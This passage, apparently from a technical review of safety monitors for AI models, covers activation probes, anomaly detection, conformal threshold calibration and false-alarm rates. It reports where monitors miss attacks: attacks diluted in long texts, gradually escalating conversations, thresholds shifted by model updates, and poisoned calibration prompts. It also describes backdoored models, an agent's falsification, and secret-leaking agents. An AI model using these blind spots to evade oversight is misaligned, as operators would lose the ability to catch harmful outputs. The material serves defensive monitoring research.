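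Average detection did not fall in the Swahili test, so the direction that separates Swahili from English probably contributed little to detecting the seven failures. But none of those failures were in Swahili. After the addition, the distance is much less useful for flagging harmful conversations in Swahili, so detecting them depends mainly on the guard. The guard flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, but the study did not test it on harmful ones.

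A developer could instead train the guard on more kinds of failure. For each of the seven kinds, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma guard on the original data and the other six, then tested it on the one left out. The average detection rate, calculated from their results, was 51.8%, compared with 31.3% for the original guard and 39.2% for the guard with both added scores. Some of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, especially the two that involve tools. The guard still detected only 1.9% of insecure code. The researchers conclude that varied training data alone is not a reliable solution. But judging by their figures, labelled examples of other failures can help more than a measure of distance, if a developer has them.

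### Models trained to misbehave in marked contexts

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for signs that a model is producing its answer in an unusual way, without assuming a cause. Unlike the monitor in MOOD, it uses the activations of the model that gives the answer, so it is closer to monitoring a car's perception network.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested distribution monitoring on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The questions covered subjects including arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

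The monitors' normal examples were correctly answered questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used only names absent from the normal examples, and the monitors had to flag the prompts with Bob-like names. Because the test prompts with Alice-like names were hard too, a monitor could not easily succeed just by detecting that a question was harder than the normal examples.

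An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. A monitor could get a perfect score on it by detecting which name was in the prompt, according to the *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, the research group behind the study. With more names, the Mahalanobis monitor did worse on most subjects, and much worse on some. Its earlier success had apparently come partly from recognising the name.

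On the harder version, the Mahalanobis monitor had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Average results over all the detectors varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on some subjects, such as which hemisphere a city is in, so there was little to detect. Detection was also close to chance for populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned to answer differently there. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that models could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods do not reliably detect.

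A better formula for the distance is unlikely to solve this. Johnston and colleagues tried many scores, including one that counts features of a sparse autoencoder that never appeared in the normal examples. Its results across subjects and layers had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer had less correlated results, but they were worse overall. No detector did well where the average activations for the two groups of names were very close relative to the spread within each group. Distribution monitors therefore did best where a probe trained on labelled examples would also have had an easy task.

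The monitor also worked when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC was 0.828 on those questions and 0.790 on questions where the rule gave a wrong answer. The monitor was detecting the context or the way of answering rather than the error, which may suit a developer looking for unreliable reasoning.

Detection improved when monitors could use unlabelled examples from the test. One method finds directions in which the test activations vary much more than the normal ones, and gives those directions extra weight. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. An operator could apply this method to stored traffic, but anomalies were common in the test and might be too rare in ordinary traffic to reveal such directions.

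Later work applies the idea to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses language models that respond normally unless the prompt contains the trigger. In one test, the trigger is a certain marker. In a harder test, it is a biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer, so no single word identifies the trigger.

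Researchers also use "anomaly" for things unrelated to activations. In *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of language-model agents, it means a failure in the agents' work, such as a planning mistake. Anomaly rates were below 3% when agents verified results but about 27% to 39% when they used tools. The monitors in MOOD also did badly on tool use, although MOOD tested deception rather than ordinary mistakes.

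### Treating all unusual prompts as unsafe

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains its monitor, T3, without any harmful examples. T3 learns from about 40,000 safe prompts, taken from public collections of instructions for AI assistants, and treats any large deviation from them as a possible threat. Three separate, smaller models, called sentence encoders, each turn a prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. T3 uses these numbers instead of the activations of the model it protects.

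For each of three encoders, T3 compares a new prompt with its nearest neighbours among the safe ones, using four measures. Two record whether the new prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any safe prompt, and how many such neighbourhoods it falls within. The other two record whether any safe prompts fall within the new prompt's neighbourhood, and how many do. T3 then scores the resulting twelve numbers using a statistical model of the same numbers for safe prompts.

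T3 did far better than existing guard models on collections of abusive posts, but its results on attacks were much more mixed. The table includes one of T3's two versions and a plain Mahalanobis distance computed from an encoder's output.

| Harmful prompts | T3, AUROC | T3, detection rate at 5% false alarms | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 98% | 0.726 |
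| AdvBench | 0.958 | 83% | 0.272 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 55% | 0.536 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 42% | 0.415 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 32% | 0.224 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 12% | 0.229 |

The detection rates depend on how one reads the paper's main error rate. The paper defines it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the monitor catches 95% of harmful ones, but its numbers fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when the monitor accepts 95% of safe ones. For example, in a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the error rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of safe prompts. The table uses the second definition.

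The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on four of the five sets of attacks, so the harmful prompts in those sets tended to look more typical than the safe ones. Many of the harmful prompts are probably short, plain instructions, close to the average of the safe collection. T3's neighbourhood measures avoid much, but not all, of this problem. T3's AUROC was lowest on XSTest, a collection of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording.

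T3's best results may also depend on testing many similar prompts together, because the size of a new prompt's neighbourhood depends on how close the other new prompts are. If a thousand abusive posts go through the monitor together, each has close neighbours among the others, so its neighbourhood is small and contains no safe prompts. This makes the post look suspicious. Among ordinary requests, the same post would have a larger neighbourhood, which might well contain some safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measures that depend on the other new prompts, the error rate rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. The higher figures are a better guide to how T3 would perform on single prompts.

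The tests in other languages do not resolve the Swahili problem. Ganguly and colleagues describe T3 as trained only on English, and report nearly the same AUROC for harmful prompts in 14 languages. But they did not test whether it accepts harmless prompts in each of those languages. A monitor that flagged everything in Hindi would also do very well on harmful prompts in Hindi. T3's near-perfect results on harmful requests about code have the same limitation, because they compared those requests with safe prompts from the general collection.

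The results therefore depend heavily on which examples the developer includes as normal. For a test on borderline but harmless requests, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 such requests, much as Feng and colleagues added Swahili. T3 then had an AUROC of up to 0.934. In another test, the normal examples were the replies that people had preferred in HH-RLHF, and each method had to detect the replies they had rejected. Every method performed at about chance. No measure of distance can flag harmful text that closely resembles the normal examples, and here the preferred replies included lists of profanities and many pairs differed by only a few words.

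If monitors work better on groups of prompts, an operator could test prompts in batches. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes using the model's hidden states to compare a batch of prompts with an attack-free reference. This could reveal an attacker who sends many variations of the same request, none of which is suspicious enough to raise an alarm alone. Detection would be harder in deployment than on a benchmark where the attacks arrive all at once, because they would be mixed into a large amount of ordinary traffic.

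## How many false alarms do the monitors raise, and do their thresholds hold?

A false alarm rate below 1% can be far too high in use. A car's monitor checks many images a second, so even a low rate can produce frequent false alarms. A language-model service handles so many harmless conversations that false alarms can greatly outnumber harmful conversations. The rate may also change after the engineer sets the threshold. In one test, it rose from 1% to 15% when the monitored model was updated, although the monitor still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before.

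### From rates to numbers of alarms

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) tested monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network used camera images to choose the points a vehicle should steer towards. The best standard monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62% of images. That is one false alarm every 16 seconds on average, at ten images a second and treating the images as independent.

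| False alarm rate per image | Average time between false alarms | False alarms per hour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10 seconds | 360 |
| 0.62% | 16 seconds | 223 |
| 0.125% | 80 seconds | 45 |
| 0.0028% | 1 hour | 1 |

Consecutive images are correlated, so false alarms can come in bursts. If a reflection on the road triggers the monitor for three seconds, it causes 30 alarms in a row. If every burst were that long, 223 false alarms an hour would amount to about seven interruptions. That is better than one every 16 seconds, but still too many for a car that brakes each time.

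For a language model, the main difficulty is that harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones. Out of a million conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the monitor would flag 90 of those.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
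| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, a reviewer would read more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. In general, if π is the share of harmful cases, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

Tests often understate this problem because they contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of monitors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. The researchers then trained their own detector on records of agents' tool calls. It had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be right. By the formula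 above, its precision at the same threshold would be about 80% in a test where half the sessions were attacks.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. Some harmless sessions in the test were deliberately similar to attacks, and changing only their share of the harmless sessions moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. An operator therefore needs to know how often ordinary users do things that look suspicious, as well as how often attacks occur.

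These detectors read tool calls, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors that read activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for detecting when an agent falsifies something, with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. Halving the false alarm rate eliminated two-thirds of the detections, evidently because many of the runs with falsification scored only slightly higher than the most suspicious neutral turns.

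### Tolerating small changes in lighting

On the race track, many false alarms came from ordinary conditions. The training images were only a sample of what the vehicle could see, and small changes in lighting during the day moved activations outside the stored patterns. Adding held-out images to the monitor's data did not solve the problem. Cheng considers a false alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

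The remedy is to store the activations that slightly altered versions of each training image could produce, along with those of the image itself. The engineer first sets a limit Δ on how much each input value may change. For each training image, an algorithm then computes lower and upper bounds on every monitored neuron's value over all changes within that limit.

For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −1 that receives the inputs 2 and 1 has the value 2 − 1 = 1. If Δ is 0.1, the first input can range from 1.9 to 2.1 and the second from 0.9 to 1.1. The neuron's lowest possible value is then 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8 and its highest is 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2. The algorithm passes such ranges on to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the layer that the monitor reads.

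A box monitor then extends its box to contain the whole range from 0.8 to 1.2 instead of only the value 1. An on-off monitor stores a 1 if the whole range is above zero and a 0 if none of it is. If the range includes both zero and positive values, the neuron could be on or off, so the monitor accepts either. For example, if the first of three neurons is certainly on, the second is uncertain and the third is certainly off, the monitor stores both 100 and 110. Many uncertain neurons produce a very large number of patterns, but a binary decision diagram can represent them compactly by leaving out the uncertain neurons.

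Cheng proves a lemma about the result: if the monitor raises an alarm for an input v, then no training input u satisfies

|v_j − u_j| ≤ Δ for every position j.

An image that differs from some training image by at most Δ in every pixel cannot cause an alarm. The engineer can also apply this limit to the values of an earlier layer instead of the pixels.

The lemma does not limit the false alarm rate, because most new images of a familiar road are not near-copies of a training image. If the car is half a metre further to the left, many pixels change by more than any reasonable Δ. The bounds can also be wider than necessary. If two neurons always have the same value, an algorithm that treats their ranges separately still allows them to differ by up to the full width of the range. The monitor then accepts some activations that no permitted change could produce, and might miss a real problem among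 them.

On the race track, the false alarm rate fell by 80%, from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected scenes absent from the training data, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, about as often as before. This was a preliminary test on one track, and by the arithmetic above, the lower rate still means a false alarm every 80 seconds. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms were of little use because they hardly ever raised an alarm.

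### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

A monitor is meant to detect problems that its designers did not foresee, so they cannot choose the threshold by testing it on those problems. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They used four monitors, including a box monitor and a Mahalanobis distance, on six image classifiers. Each monitor had to detect the classifier's errors on a mixture of ordinary images and one of nine threats, such as new classes, blur or adversarial attacks. The researchers chose the threshold using four different sets of images:

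- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

At first they chose the thresholds that maximised the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and detection rate. In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image, because errors greatly outnumber correct outputs in some of the sets. If 80% of the outputs are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 80% and a detection rate of 100%, which gives a high F1 score of 0.89.

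The researchers then tried two alternatives. One was to balance the numbers of right and wrong outputs before maximising F1. The other was to maximise the geometric mean

g = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)),

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Balanced F1 led to thresholds that caught more errors, while the geometric mean led to fewer false alarms.

Across 1,728 experiments, thresholds worked best when researchers chose them using examples of the same threat that the monitor was tested on. Many researchers, including Lee and colleagues, tune their monitors on such examples, so the monitors would probably perform worse in use than in their tests. When the threat was unknown, the best approach was to use ordinary images alone and maximise the geometric mean. Adding examples of other threats was not a good substitute for examples of the tested threat. Dang and colleagues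 suggest that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong outputs, so the best threshold for the mixture suits none of the individual threats.

An operator who starts from a limit on false alarms can set the threshold without any examples of harm, because the false alarm rate depends only on how safe examples score. The detection rate at that threshold remains unknown until harmful examples arrive.

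### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that keeps a promised false alarm rate without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The operator sets aside n safe examples that were not used to build the monitor and records their scores s_1, …, s_n. For a new input x with score s(x), Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute the following, written here for monitors on which a higher score is more suspicious:

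p(x) = (1 + the number of safe examples with s_i ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if p(x) is at most α, the promised false alarm rate. With 99 safe examples and α = 0.05, it raises an alarm if at most four of them score at least as high as the input, since (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. When a new safe input is sorted by score together with the 99 safe examples, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions if nothing distinguishes it from the others. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the top five, however good or bad the score is.

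With 999 safe examples and a guaranteed false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, p(x) is low enough for an alarm only if x scores higher than every example, so the threshold is the highest score seen. With fewer examples, no threshold can guarantee that rate, and the monitor must never raise an alarm. In general, guaranteeing a rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 examples. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that help maintain machines. A 1% limit requires 99 examples, but each calibration had only 50 engines, so the monitor never intervened at that limit.

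A threshold equal to the highest score among the 999 "safe" examples is sensitive to mistakes in the data. If one of those examples is really an unnoticed attack, its score may become the threshold, and the monitor will then miss every attack with the same score or lower.

The earlier range monitor for street scenes used nearly the same method, but Hashemi and colleagues left out the two 1s in the formula. With 100 calibration images, their rule flags a new image if it ranks among the top six of the 101 images, including itself, so the expected false alarm rate is 5.9%, slightly above the intended 5%. The monitor raised three false alarms on 100 new images, and six when it read one layer earlier. Both counts are about what one would expect.

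The promised false-alarm rate is also only an average over the sets of safe examples an operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that an operator with an "unlucky" set may get too many false alarms for as long as the threshold is in use. With 999 examples and the threshold at the highest score, there is about a 14% chance (0.998^999) that the true rate is more than 0.2%, twice the promised rate.

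An operator who wants more certainty needs more data. Gao gives a formula for the number of independent safe examples needed to be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is within the limit. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Promised false alarm rate | Examples needed to keep it on average | Examples needed to be 95% sure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
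| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

These are the minimum numbers needed to set any threshold, and a monitor that barely meets them may have a higher threshold than necessary. Gao's test on high-stakes requests had a 5% limit on false alarms and 69 safe examples for calibration, so the threshold had to be the highest score among those examples. The monitor that combined words and activations then raised false alarms on only 0.7% of the harmless test requests and detected 64% of the high-stakes ones. With more calibration data, the operator could have lowered the threshold and detected more.

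Conformal calibration limits false alarms even if the score is useless, so the detection rate still depends on the score. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated monitors that score a language model's output as it appears. They chose the most sensitive threshold for which

(n / (n + 1)) × (share of safe examples flagged) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1%, this again means flagging none of the safe examples. The false alarm rates stayed within their limits on two collections of harmful conversations. A small model trained to judge harm token by token detected nearly all the harmful outputs in one collection, while a general guard model detected less than 80% in the other, even at loose limits.

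### When use differs from calibration

The argument about ranks requires the safe examples and the new safe inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but summer calibration images and later winter images do not, because the winter images may tend to score higher. Similarly, a set of English conversations was not enough for the monitor in the MOOD benchmark to handle harmless Swahili correctly.

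A small shift in scores can greatly change the false alarm rate because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution, where few safe examples score. For example, if safe scores follow a bell curve and all rise by one standard deviation after calibration, many more of them will cross the threshold.

| Promised false alarm rate | Rate after the shift | Increase |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 26% | 5 times |
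| 1% | 9.2% | 9 times |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 times |

A stricter limit makes the relative increase larger. If the scores of harmful inputs rise by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, because each harmful input keeps its rank among the harmless ones.

Gao saw a threshold fail in this way on AgentDojo, the test environment with planted instructions. Calibration on 100 cases gave 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would be below 8.9%. On test cases with different user tasks, the rate was 18.7% for a monitor that used only activations and 20% for one that also used the text. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had less than a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms.

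Robot monitors have the same problem on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that when a threshold is calibrated on successful runs of familiar tasks, its guarantee holds only approximately on unfamiliar ones. The paper notes that calibrating this way is standard practice because nobody has runs of the unfamiliar tasks in advance.

If conditions change slowly, an operator can give recent examples more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves limits on how far such a method can miss its target. The error is small if conditions drift slowly or if plenty of data have arrived since the last sudden change. But somebody has to confirm that the recent examples are safe.

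A monitor can also adjust its own threshold. It raises the threshold slightly after each alarm and lowers it by a much smaller amount after each input without one, which keeps the share of alarms at a chosen level α however the inputs change. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that the threshold also adapts to real faults. If a fault permanently raises all scores by δ, and η is the size of the adjustment, the fault causes only about δ/η extra alarms in total. With δ = 1 and η = 0.05, that is about 20 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returns to α, so an operator who looks only at that rate would see nothing wrong.

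### Probes after a model update

Developers often replace the model that a probe reads, and this can shift the probe's scores even if the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later version and left the probe and threshold unchanged.

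The researchers tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. In the first phase, most updates went from a base model, which only continues text, to a version trained to follow instructions. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second phase, nearly all the updates started from a model that already followed instructions, and the rate at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one.

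The largest increase in the false-alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. The table gives five examples. Its first column of figures averages the change over many random divisions of the harmless prompts, so the value for the first update is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.

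| Update | Change in false alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-following | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-following | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | × 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
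| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The last update is more dangerous than the first. Users soon complain if a service blocks 15% of harmless prompts, but an operator may welcome fewer alarms without realising that the probe now misses almost two-thirds of the harmful prompts.

The second phase is probably the better guide for a company replacing one chat model with another. Most updates in that phase did little damage, and in both cases where the false alarm rate doubled, the prompt format had changed along with the model. The first phase also fed instruction-following models plain text without their usual formatting. The study shows that an unchanged AUROC is no evidence of an unchanged false alarm rate, but it does not establish how often updates cause problems in commercial services.

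Training a model to be safer may affect a probe more than other training does. Shire and Kim trained some copies of Mistral-7B on general instructions and others on safety examples. On a logarithmic scale, the safety training moved the false alarm rate more than five times as far from its target as the general training did. They suspect that safety training shifts the activations of harmless prompts towards those the probe classifies as harmful.

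Most of the change came from the average and the spread of the harmless scores, so the researchers propose a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold T and runs them through the new model. If the scores had mean μ_0 and standard deviation σ_0 before the update, and μ_1 and σ_1 after it, the estimated change in the false alarm rate is

G = Q((T − μ_1)/σ_1) / Q((T − μ_0)/σ_0),

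where Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, take a threshold of 2.33 and scores whose mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and whose standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2. Then G is 6.4, so the operator should expect about six times as many false alarms.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. It gave a warning in 92% of the cases where the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and no warning in 90% of the others. A rule based on the AUROC detected only 2% of the cases where the rate had changed this much. Counting how many of the stored prompts the probe now flags worked about as well as the formula (94% and 89%), so an operator doesn't need to assume a bell curve.

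The operator can then use the same prompts to set a new threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, for example 1.02% for a target of 1%. The new threshold may not restore the detection rate. For the first update in the table, the rate was 40% before the update and 35% with the new threshold. The stored prompts also need protection. If an attacker replaces ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that score very high, those ten account for all the false alarms that a 1% target allows, so the new threshold lies above the score of every harmless prompt. With that threshold, the probe detected less than 2% of harmful prompts.

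### Calls, replies and whole tasks

A false alarm rate means little until the operator has decided what counts as one case. A monitor can score every token, every step an agent takes or a whole task. If it scores n steps of a harmless task, and each has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Gao uses this formula to show how quickly a rate of 5% per step grows.

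| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

If the steps are not independent, the result can be anywhere between p and np (capped at 100%). Two monitors with the same false alarm rate per step can therefore interrupt very different numbers of tasks, depending on whether their false alarms are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few.

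In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave one agent a secret, such as a password-like token, and told it never to share it. A second agent then asked for the secret over as many as 20 rounds. Before each call to the model, a linear probe read the first agent's activations to predict whether the call would reveal the secret. With a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of the calls that revealed the secret.

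Stopping the agent at any alarm would also have ended most of the harmless episodes. In the test, the episodes in which the second agent asked for the secret had about 20 scored calls each. If harmless episodes were about as long and the false alarms independent, 64% of them would have had at least one false alarm. To limit false alarms to 5% of harmless 20-call episodes, the false alarm rate per call would have to be about 0.26%, and the probe would probably catch fewer leaks at that threshold.

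A more direct solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. The operator takes the highest score from each safe task and applies the conformal formula to those maxima. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for a probe on robot policies, with successful runs as the safe tasks. Schirmer and colleagues likewise count an alarm anywhere in a safe output as one false alarm. This method does not assume that the steps within a task are independent, and it works as well for long tasks as for short ones if the calibration tasks are similar in length.

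The drawback is that a task with a thousand steps counts as only one example, so scoring more steps of the same task does not add examples. Gao's second test, with agents that used a web application, had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. At least 29 are needed to be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is below 10%, so the monitor had no valid threshold and never raised an alarm, even though its AUROC was 0.87.

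The right unit for the false alarm rate depends on the fallback. If an alarm ends the task, the operator should limit the share of harmless tasks with any alarm. If it only sends one step to a second, slower check, the rate per step better measures how much extra checking false alarms cause. Results that mix the two units are hard to use. *AgentDecept*, for example, gives its probe's false alarm rate per turn but its detection rate per run, so an operator cannot tell from those figures how many harmless runs the probe would interrupt.

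## Which inputs and failures do probes miss?

A probe that catches most attacks in short texts can miss nearly all of them in very long ones. In Google's tests on Gemini, a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in long ones. Other probes have worked well on new subjects and writing styles. How much a probe misses depends on what it is meant to detect and how the new inputs differ from its training data.

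### What the Gemini study tested

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. Only 41 were conversations that built up to an attack over several turns, and none was a long text. The researchers then tested the probes on nine kinds of input.

| Kind of input | Used in training | Used to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes |
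| Harmless: short questions about security | Yes | No |
| Harmless: security conversations of several turns | Yes | No |
| Harmless: long ordinary prompts | No | No |
| Attacks: short prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks: conversations of several turns | Yes | No |
| Attacks: long prompts | No | No |
| Attacks: known jailbreaks | No | No |
| Attacks: prompts that Gemini rewrote to evade detection | No | No |

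Even the familiar kinds of prompt differed between training and test. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts from another. The threshold was set on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, while all the ordinary test prompts were about coding.

The researchers compared probes by the same weighted error they used to set the threshold. It weights false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions by 2.

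### Attacks inside long texts

The researchers built the long prompts by having Gemini recall public code related to a request and using that code as padding. They put the attack at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The table gives the results for these prompts and for multi-turn conversations. The last three rows are for language models that read and judge the text.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
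|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Selected probe (highest ten-token average) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Linear probe with moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Highest single token, trained with attention | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
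| Highest single token, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 20.85% | 13.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 27.41% | 14.75% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks because the padding diluted the attack's score. Two probes that used only the highest-scoring token for each head missed none, but they flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long texts. The selected probe avoided both problems by averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum.

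The attention probe failed because the text length changed, not because its design was weak. On twelve public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, its median AUROC was about 0.975, among the best of the designs tested. Training on long texts also cut its miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost. That training helped little with conversations of several turns, where the probe still missed 29%.

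A single weighted error can hide such a gap. In an earlier version of the measure, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the researchers set the thresholds accordingly. The attention probe then missed 92% of long attacks, yet its weighted error was 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's and close to the selected probe's 0.88%. The researchers raised the weight because the earlier one led to extremely high miss rates.

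The published percentages fit a test set of only 231 long attacks, so the selected probe's 3.03% miss rate would be 7 misses, and small differences between the better probes mean little. The researchers also knew about the problem with long texts when they designed the probe, and they chose it after comparing designs on the test sets. The result shows that developers can fix a gap they know about, but it is weaker evidence that the same probe would handle a change nobody had considered.

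### Conversations that become harmful gradually

The multi-turn attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and escalate until the request is plainly malicious. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, compared with 8.58% of short attacks. It also flagged 11.48% of the harmless conversations, which build up in the same gradual way but never become malicious.

Dilution probably explains some of the misses, since the harmless opening lowers the average score and the mean linear probe did worst. But rules that react strongly to the worst passage caused false alarms. The moving average missed only 5.41% of the attacks but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations, which would make it useless to a company that serves security professionals.

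These conversations were also difficult for the language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many attacks as the selected probe but raised more false alarms, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were fairly close to the probe's. The false alarm rates are uncertain because they were measured on only 61 harmless conversations. The training data contained just 41 attacks of this kind. More examples might well help, but the study did not vary their number.

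### Why did the high-stakes probes generalise better?

McKenzie and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their high-stakes probes, trained only on synthetic texts, averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical notes, exchanges involving software tools and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The researchers had set aside no development examples from two of these datasets, so they could not have adjusted the probes to them.

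The two studies' results differ partly because they measure success differently, so the AUROC of 0.91 does not contradict the Gemini study's high miss rates. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best high-stakes probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model in the comparison detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should act alone where a false alarm directly affects users.

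The high-stakes tests introduced new subjects and styles, while the hardest Gemini tests hid a familiar kind of request in very long text. The high-stakes probes read activations from Llama-3.3-70B, which accepts at most about 128,000 tokens, so they could not have been tested on prompts as long as Gemini's.

Which rule works best also depends on what the probe has to detect. An attack inserted into code is confined to one passage, whereas the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole text. For detecting high-stakes conversations, probes that averaged over all tokens did best. Taking the highest 40-token average, which resembles the rule that fixed the Gemini probe, was less reliable. It did nearly as well only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to reveal the stakes.

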